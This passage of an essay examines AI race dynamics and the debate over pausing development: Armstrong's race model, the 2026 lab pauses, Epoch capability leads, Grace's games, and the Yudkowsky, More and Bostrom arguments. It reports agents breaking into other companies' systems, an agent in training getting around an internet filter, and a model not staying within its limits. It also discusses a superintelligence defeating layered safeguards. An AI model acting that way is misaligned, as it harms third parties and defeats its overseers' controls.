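More teams and more enmity both increase the danger here. Surprisingly, so does knowing how skilled the other teams are. When everyone's skill is public, the team behind can overtake an overly careful leader by taking fewer precautions. The leader therefore sets its safety level at its lead in skill divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.2 ahead, with an enmity of 1, chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 per cent risk.

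All of this matters less if skill counts for much more than cutting corners. If each team also knows only its own skill, adding teams can even reduce the risk, because only unskilled teams cut corners and an unskilled team is unlikely to win a large race. With a maximum skill of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five.

In 2013 the no-knowledge case described the field fairly well, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies now publish test results within days of a release, so they know roughly who is ahead and by how little. When leads are small, the model predicts the least safety in this case.

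The model gives little support to the founders' reasoning. When enmity is 1 and the teams have no knowledge of skill, adding a fifth team raises the risk from 75 to 80 per cent. The model treats every team as equally willing to cut corners. If one of the five instead insisted on complete safety while the other four competed as the model predicts, it would win about one race in 5,000 when the maximum skill is 1. A founder who planned to be more careful could win more often only by being far more skilled than the others or by taking some of the same risks.

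Armstrong and colleagues' model is too simple to measure the real danger. Its race has a single finish and gives no warning, whereas real developers release many systems and can learn from accidents. Its teams also cannot make agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues recommend agreements, building trust and merging teams. Carrying out OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help a rival would have been such a merger.

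### Promises and pauses in 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, promising to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

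The change follows from the company's founding argument. If stopping only lets a less careful developer go ahead, then a company should stop only when it is far enough in front. But a company without that lead is under more pressure to take risks, so the new rule removes the promise to stop when it would matter most. Yudkowsky's "controlled ascent" of 2001 had the same weakness, because the AI could pause only for as long as its rivals were behind.

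A few months later, several developers did pause. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful actions, for two weeks. It wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models breached three organizations during badly configured tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

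OpenAI stopped more work in September, after an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access on the 20th and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), the company paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

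These pauses are good evidence against the claim that developers have no choice. OpenAI had close competitors and stopped anyway. It was also under investigation in Washington, and an agent that attacks other companies endangers its owner's business. The race model leaves out this kind of pressure because the only accident it includes is the final disaster.

But the pauses were limited. Each followed an accident or a failed test, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Their rivals did not wait, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, while OpenAI's most capable models were still under restrictions.

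On 12 September Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and then cooperating globally. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Anthropic committed unilaterally to accepting the evaluators, and Altman promised to match that commitment.

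Neither company committed to slowing down alone. The evaluators could make a slowdown possible, however, by giving each company some assurance that the other was keeping its word, which Vinge's frightened governments lacked. A few days later Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. Meta nevertheless joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September in signing a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. By early October 2026 no group of companies had announced an agreement to delay anything together.

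### What one refusal would buy

People can now partly check the claim behind the inevitability argument, that if one developer stops, another soon reaches the same point. The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of more than fifty tests into a single index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led the index, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and the median one led for about seven weeks.

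The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times". But Epoch counted every change of leading model, even when both models came from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, lost first place to OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and the two together led for 194 days. So the seven-week figure is not how long a company typically stays ahead.

The time other companies took to match OpenAI's models is a better estimate of how much delay its refusal would have caused. The table uses Epoch's scores.

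| OpenAI model | Released | First match by another company | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (150.0) | 7 August 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.4) | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (154.7) | 11 December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (155.6) | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (157.9) | 5 March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (158.3) | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (161.3) | 23 April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (161.0, a near match) | 47 |

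If OpenAI had released nothing during this period and its rivals had kept to the same schedule, the best available model would have arrived seven to fifteen weeks later. Removing Anthropic's releases instead would have caused almost no delay, because OpenAI had usually reached each level first. The inevitability argument is therefore strongest for a developer in second place, whose refusal barely changes what exists. Such a developer also has the weakest claim that it must stay in the race to keep a reckless leader from reaching a new level first, because the leader has already done so.

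If several developers refused, the delay would be longer. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch's table, came out in May 2026 with about the same score as Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier. If every American developer had stopped, Chinese developers might have reached the American level about half a year later, or later still if they had been learning from American models. That delay is far shorter than the decades Leitl wanted.

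These figures record when companies released models, not when they finished them. They also cannot show how other developers would respond if one stopped. The others might slow down, since a company may hurry a release because a rival has just made one, or they might speed up by hiring the researchers and taking over the customers of the one that stopped. The index does not measure how dangerous a model is or how carefully its developer tested it, which is what the founders said would set them apart.

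Small leads are also uncertain. In June ProPakistani reported that Epoch ranked Claude Fable 5 one point above GPT-5.5 Pro, but Epoch's later table puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3. Epoch counts any increase, however small, as a change at the top, and says several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

The table also has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. Anthropic reported that the model could find software security flaws on its own, and let selected partners use it to find and fix flaws before its public release. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 major organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos.

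So even a delay of weeks can be useful if people spend it on defences, which is the kind of answer Yudkowsky had asked Leitl for in 2001. Anthropic could offer this delay only because it had built the model. But the delay was valuable because other developers were likely to have similar models soon, and Anthropic's own progress was one of their reasons to hurry.

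## Since 2022: the public call to stop, and the Extropians' answers

On 22 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Katja Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a long essay asking why people who feared AI so rarely tried to slow it down. Grace worked at AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. Her essay (Grace, 2022) told the history of her own community as a joke. Some people resolve to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, work on it for fifteen years and give up. Someone then suggests trying to stop dangerous AI, and they reply that this would mean coordinating a great many people, and that they are not delusional.

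The Singularity Institute had reasoned much like this when it preferred a plan that needed one talented group over a treaty that needed every government. Grace objected that people met the difficulty of the first plan with enthusiasm but treated the difficulty of slowing AI as a reason to stop thinking about it. She did not claim that slowing AI would be easy.

### Technologies that people held back

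Grace argued that the world leaves most possible technologies unbuilt, including valuable ones. Many countries with little in common have barely pursued cloning humans or genetically altering babies, though no agreement between them requires restraint. China imprisoned a scientist who edited embryos. Biologists organized a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s and then wrote rules for themselves. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

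Neglect can also hold a technology back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concluded that economic forces are weaker than people assume.

These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever is possible and profitable. They are weaker evidence against Vinge's version, which was about the advantage a technology gives over rivals. A country that refuses to clone people does not expect to lose a war because of it. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Nine countries have them, though many others could have built them and did not.

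The strep example also shows that restraint can do harm. If a vaccine would have prevented even a tenth of those deaths, the ban led to 50,000 deaths a year. Max More could use the same example against her.

### Is it really an arms race?

People who accept that restraint is possible often argue that it would be foolish, because a less careful rival would win. Grace replied with a series of simple games. In one, two players each have ten units of wealth and decide whether to build a weapon, which costs one unit. If only one builds, that player takes everything the other has. This is an ordinary arms race, in which each player does better by building, whatever the other does.

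She then supposed that if anyone builds, everything is destroyed. Then nobody has a reason to build, even if the other player does. Grace made the same point in a later article, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), saying that the winner of an AI race may be the AI.

Few people are certain of disaster, so she also tried a 50 per cent chance. The table gives one player's average result.

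| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player's best choice is to do what the other does, so if both expect restraint, neither has a reason to break it. With these payoffs, the same is true whenever the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 per cent. A player should always build if the chance is below that range and never build if it is above it.

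Grace reported that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. In her game, a researcher with that estimate would always build. But she stressed that her numbers were invented and that the loss from extinction is far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If disaster means a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold falls from 45 to about 8 per cent, and the typical researcher is close to preferring mutual restraint. The upper threshold stays at 90 per cent, so almost anyone who is sure that the rival will build should still build too. It therefore matters a great deal whether each side can check what the other is doing.

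Grace also made a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also helps the other. In one example, an AI built without safety work has a 7 per cent chance of killing everyone and another 7 per cent chance of leaving the world stuck with something mediocre. The rival puts all its effort into speed and would spoil one good outcome in twenty. A side that does the same has an even chance of winning, while a side that works only on safety is certain to lose.

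In her model, safety work is a better choice than racing because it brings the rival's AI to half its possible safety. A rough check supports this. If every bad outcome counts as a total loss, racing loses about 16 per cent of the possible value and safety work loses about 12 per cent.

In the race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2013, a loser's precautions are wasted. Grace's assumption is more realistic as long as companies publish their safety research and rivals use it. But her assumption supports doing safety work without building a rival AI, which is a weaker conclusion than that everyone should slow down.

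### Coordination and time

Grace pointed out that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because nobody who understands what sand is wants to eat it. This takes neither a world government nor a treaty that everyone is tempted to break, which is how many people picture coordination. If AI is bad for whoever builds it, spreading good information might be enough. Social disapproval can also change behaviour without a treaty, and countries with similar worries can pass similar laws separately.

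But a few people who eat sand harm only themselves, while a single laboratory that ignores the consensus could kill everyone. Social pressure therefore has to work much better for AI than for most things. Still, training the most advanced models takes billions of dollars and hundreds of skilled people, so a reckless founder has to persuade investors and engineers who have also heard the warnings.

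Grace answered Yudkowsky's old challenge to name one specific regulation that would help. She argued that people need to understand a particular kind of research to speed it up, but that rules written without that understanding slow things down every day, usually by accident. This is convincing if slowing everything is useful, but it does not address Yudkowsky's other worry, that a clumsy rule would slow the careful teams and miss the reckless ones.

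When Grace wrote, Yudkowsky still thought voluntary restraint would achieve very little. She quoted his prediction that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. In another 2022 passage, he wrote that all the powerful developers refraining together "just delays this time limit", unless progress in both hardware and software halted completely across the whole Earth.

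Grace thought that even a year's delay would be valuable, because some of the world's eight billion people could use the time to work on the problem. Public opinion can also change quickly, as it did at the start of the pandemic in February 2020, and a year's delay might lead people to allow more. She suspected that people who worry about AI tend to treat any delay that cannot last forever as worthless.

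The most difficult objections concern when to delay, assuming delay is possible. Leitl had warned in 2001 that unused computing power would build up while software lagged behind. If a pause stops research but not chip production, the first team to resume could make a much larger jump. Safety researchers may also learn more from advanced systems than from primitive ones, so if only a few months of delay are possible, it may be better to save them for the end. Grace listed this second argument herself and said it could go either way. But people who wait for the right moment may be unable to stop when they need to, because they have never practised.

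### Five public calls

Three months later the idea had become a public campaign. The table sets out five calls in the terms used for the earlier debate.

| Call | What it asks for | When work could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Coordinated delay: laboratories pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and governments impose a pause if they refuse | After at least six months, with shared safety rules |
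| Yudkowsky's TIME article, March 2023 | Enforced prohibition: a worldwide shutdown of large training runs | No date and no test |
| "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", September 2025 | Enforced prohibition: a global ban on advanced AI, the computers for it and research on better algorithms | No date, though its writers seem to favour building superintelligence eventually |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Enforced prohibition, limited to superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
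| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Preparation for coordinated delay | Nothing stops yet |

None of them asks one company to abstain while the others carry on, so the inevitability argument is weaker here. Critics have to show that the others would refuse to join or would cheat.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, organized the March 2023 letter. Skeptic magazine lists Elon Musk, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signers. No major laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, four months after the letter.

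The institute's October 2025 statement went further and set two conditions for ending the ban. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) quotes them as "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Samantha Atkins had pressed something like the second condition on Leitl in 2000. The ban is hard to apply because the statement defines superintelligence by its ability to outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody can measure that before building the system, and in a hard takeoff, measuring it afterwards would be too late.

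The Mindplex article, by a writer who considers creating superhuman "mind children" a cosmic duty, gives the standard case against such a ban. The writer argues that the 2023 letter failed, that investors and armies want the technology, and that a ban would push research to China, rogue states or criminals. The writer also thinks the only protection against a bad superintelligence is a good one. In 2000 Yudkowsky defended his own project in nearly the same way.

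The argument about criminals is weak as long as the most advanced training needs enormous data centres. The argument about China is stronger, but it assumes that China would refuse a mutual agreement. Grace suggested to the contrary in 2022 that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries do so.

"Pacing the Frontier" was the most modest of the five calls, but the people building the systems signed it. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published it on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories urged the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools"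 for controlling the speed of automated AI research, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the ability to slow down if it ever became necessary, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing no matter what the others do. If Grace's third game is more accurate, each would prefer to slow down if the others did, but they have no way to check. Monitoring would help in either case, so the employees did not need to settle which game the companies were in. Altman also said on a podcast that people might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden" against its new abilities.

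The letter's weakness is that nobody has to decide in advance when slowing down becomes necessary. Meanwhile some researchers were openly working on recursive self-improvement, which Leitl had most wanted to prevent. The magazine Foom reported that a workshop on the subject, planned for April 2026 at a leading AI conference, expected more than 500 people. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, called such research "unconscionable". An organizer replied that the field was at an early stage and that research on its safety would be welcome.

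### What Yudkowsky changed his mind about

Yudkowsky did not sign the March 2023 letter, because he thought it asked for too little. A week later, in TIME, he called on governments to shut down the large computer clusters that train AI, limit the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the limit as methods improved. He also wanted governments to track every advanced chip and make no exceptions for armies. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. This was close to the worldwide halt that he had named a year earlier as the only exception.

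In 2000 he had been appalled when Leitl proposed destroying laboratories. What changed most after that was his estimate of the danger. At the time, he gave his own design at least a 30 per cent chance of success and expected a nanotechnological war if nobody built it. By 2023 he thought that a superhuman AI built by anything like current methods would most likely kill everyone, whoever made it. He no longer believed that going first would improve the outcome, so the expectation that someone else would build it became a reason to stop everyone.

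Yudkowsky also wanted a different kind of enforcement than Leitl, who at his most extreme had spoken as though anyone with good enough reasons could attack. Yudkowsky objected at the time that every frightened person would claim the same right. A treaty with published rules answers much of that objection, because governments decide together and developers know in advance what is forbidden.

His question whether Leitl knew better than the builders has also lost most of its force. Today's developers cannot fully interpret the networks they train, so they have less private knowledge to appeal to. More than a thousand of their employees have also asked for the means to slow down.

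Other objections remain. A treaty does not bind a country that never signed it, so bombing that country's data centre would still impose one group's judgement on people who had not agreed. The arithmetic problem with Leitl's case also applies here. Suppose an air strike has a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people. If only expected deaths count, the strike is worthwhile when the data centre has more than about a 1 in 800 chance of killing everyone. No intelligence agency can estimate the risk that precisely, and a government with other motives could easily claim that it exceeds the threshold.

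Enforcers therefore need a rule that does not depend on anyone's estimate of doom. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, suggest that nobody be allowed to keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight of these chips together can do about eight times as many operations per second as the limit Hibbard proposed in 2003. At the time, Yudkowsky was sceptical that any enforceable rule would help. Leitl had also wanted to limit hardware. Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026) notes that the book became a bestseller and that people cited it in Congress and the House of Lords.

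The chip rule is easy to state, but it becomes less useful as software improves, because the same eight chips can then do more. The book therefore also calls for a ban on research into better algorithms. Such research needs little equipment, so enforcing the ban would mean watching what people write and publish. Brian Atkins asked in 2000 who would read every line of code, and his question still has no good answer in this part of the plan.

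### The Extropians meet again

On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky, Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More debated the question online. Vita-More, a futurist and former leading member of the Extropians list, announced the event to a later Extropian group. Her invitation (Vita-More 2025, *AI and Human Change*) described the speakers as four longtime friends with different views and promised "better questions—not reassurances".

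Yudkowsky argued that people cannot inspect the inner workings of language models, and that a superintelligence built by such opaque methods would lead to human extinction. It could kill people without hating them, in order to use their atoms for something else, as Leitl had argued in 2000. Mindplex reports that Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. He would count humanity's survival as a success even if it took a conventional war.

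Sandberg took a middle position. An unsigned summary of the recording, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), gives more detail than Mindplex, though its wording may not be exact. According to the summary, Sandberg compared safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice may cover. He thought enough imperfect layers might be sufficient, though he admitted they would eventually fail. He also thought dull, bureaucratic treaties have more influence than people expect, but that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons because it keeps getting smaller and more efficient.

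Layers of safeguards help when they have different weaknesses. Five safeguards that each miss one attack in ten would let through only one in 100,000 if they failed independently. A machine smarter than its keepers could look for a way past all five, and their failures would then no longer be independent. So Sandberg's approach is much more convincing for systems that people still understand than for the one Yudkowsky fears.

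Vita-More wanted humans and machines to adapt to each other. The Human+ AI Project, which organized the event, argues against Yudkowsky on its website that metaphors about machines with rigid goals ignore feedback and oversight and "collapse possibility into inevitability". This criticism fairly applies to the title of his book, which states a probability as a certainty. But someone who put the risk at 20 per cent might still want a ban.

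More pressed Yudkowsky on why many AIs with different training and starting points would all turn against people. He also doubted that anyone could prevent AI development without a worldwide authoritarian government, which he also considered a threat to humanity. In the Stellar Moments summary, Yudkowsky replies to the first point that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly, would treat people much as an AI with one goal would. That is true if none of the goals is friendly, but More was asking why none would be.

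According to the same summary, Yudkowsky said that he and More disagreed about predictions, not values. This is only partly right, because More also gives great weight to freedom from central control and to people who will die soon.

Yudkowsky still hoped for superintelligence through uploading human minds. He thought a hundred very paranoid uploads might change one member of the group at a time, watch the results, and work their way up carefully. He trusted this more than AI because people start out friendly, and others can tell whether someone who has become smarter is still friendly. Sandberg has also long supported uploading.

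This is close to what Leitl proposed in 2001 and 2002, when he wanted limits on hardware, a temporary restriction on self-improving AI, and uploads before machines. Yudkowsky asked then how uploads could possibly come first, and he now has to answer the same question about his own plan. His answer is a ban lasting decades, whereas Leitl hoped that slowing the most dangerous projects might be enough. Leitl was not on the panel and has played no visible part in the public debate since 2022, so his posts of 2002 remain the clearest record of his view.

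### More's case against a halt

More had set out his position in a 2023 essay on "existential opportunity". Borrowing from the writer Rohit Krishnan, he listed eight conditions that would all have to hold before an AI could destroy humanity. The AI would have to be really intelligent, able to act in the world, uncontrollable, unique, alien in its morality, self-improving, deceptive and "agentic" (able to pursue aims of its own). If each condition had a 50 per cent probability, multiplying them would give 0.4 per cent.

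David Wood (2023), the transhumanist who reported Legg's talk in 2009, objected in *The rise of AI* that AI can go wrong in many ways and that the probabilities of separate disasters add up. Ten independent routes with a 2 per cent chance each give a total of about 18 per cent. Multiplying probabilities is correct for steps that must all happen, while Wood's method is correct for alternative routes. More's list includes conditions that a disaster would not need, such as there being only one AI, since several could be as deadly.

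More replied in a comment that he had been uneasy about multiplying and had ended up giving his own list of obstacles instead. He maintained that Wood's method suited the full range of AI risks but not the specific scenario in which a single AI kills everyone.

He also denied wanting AI without precautions. His "Proactionary Principle" starts from a presumption in favour of freedom to innovate, then allows for reasonable precautions. He wanted courts to hold the makers and users of AI responsible through liability law, product recalls and insurance. He opposed a central department of AI, arguing that agencies follow their own incentives and are often captured by the industries they regulate. He cited American nuclear regulation as a bad example.

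Liability is a sensible response to accidents like the 2026 break-ins, where the victims can sue and insurers can raise prices. But it cannot punish a company for killing everyone, and a company that a much smaller disaster would bankrupt has little reason to insure against a larger one. Wood suggested tolerating errors that cause local harm, because people learn from them, and treating errors that could cause global ruin differently. More did not directly dispute the distinction, but said real agencies rarely behave as well as people imagine.

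His moral argument, which he had already used against Joy, is that a halt kills people too. At the January meeting he said that AI might save everyone now alive from dying of ageing. The argument's strength depends on how soon AI would produce a cure, because a halt kills people only if it delays the cure.

In *A conversation with Max More*, a podcast hosted by the transhumanist Giulio Prisco, More himself was sceptical that language models would lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the near future. If he is right, stopping the training of larger language models would cause few deaths and prevent little danger. His view is consistent, but deaths from delay would then be a weak argument against this particular halt. He also recommends "biostasis", or preserving people's bodies or brains after death in the hope of reviving them later. Anyone who trusts that method would lose much less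 by waiting, though very few people have signed up for it.

### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate what would be lost by waiting. He compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to have risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill them. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a successful superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

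His simplest model considers only people alive now. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, he assumes their yearly risk of death would stay at about 0.07 per cent, that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it now gives a longer life on average when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97 per cent.

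The result is less surprising than it looks, because the calculation compares building now with never building and counts a 1,400-year life as 35 times as good as a 40-year one. The threshold falls to 83 per cent if the value of a life grows only with the square root of its length, or to 33 per cent if superintelligence adds only 20 years.

Bostrom then allows the risk to fall while people wait. Someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in a given year, so waiting is worthwhile as long as it improves the odds by more than that. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year. The first year raises the chance of survival from 50 to 55 per cent. After about nine years the risk is below 20 per cent, and each further year gains too little to justify waiting. Bostrom similarly finds that the best delay is usually less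 than ten years unless the risk is very high and safety improves slowly, and that it is often zero when the risk is low.

This is a more careful version of Yudkowsky's old point about 150,000 deaths a day. The two men now seem to disagree about the size of the risk, since Yudkowsky thinks disaster nearly certain. At a risk above 97 per cent, building now is the wrong choice even in Bostrom's simplest model. In his model, never building can also be the best choice if the risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress. Someone who accepted his method and shared Yudkowsky's estimate could therefore support a long ban.

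The method leaves out everyone not yet born. In 2002 Bostrom's rule of thumb was to maximize the chance of avoiding an existential disaster, and in 2003 he showed that, if future generations count, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made disaster less likely. He has not withdrawn either claim. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he had set aside the analysis for future people, and that other important factors would affect which timing was best overall. The 97 per cent figure therefore concerns what would be best for people alive today, and is not advice to humanity to accept that risk.

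For many of the cases he modelled, Bostrom recommends developing capable AI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers could study the finished system during the pause. He warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

His advice depends on the leading company having time to pause in the final stage. In 2025 and 2026 other companies usually matched OpenAI's best models within seven to fifteen weeks, so a leader that stopped alone for two years would lose control of the decision. It would need its rivals to stop too, and a way to check that they had. The employees' letter asked governments to start preparing for such a joint stop before anyone reached that stage.
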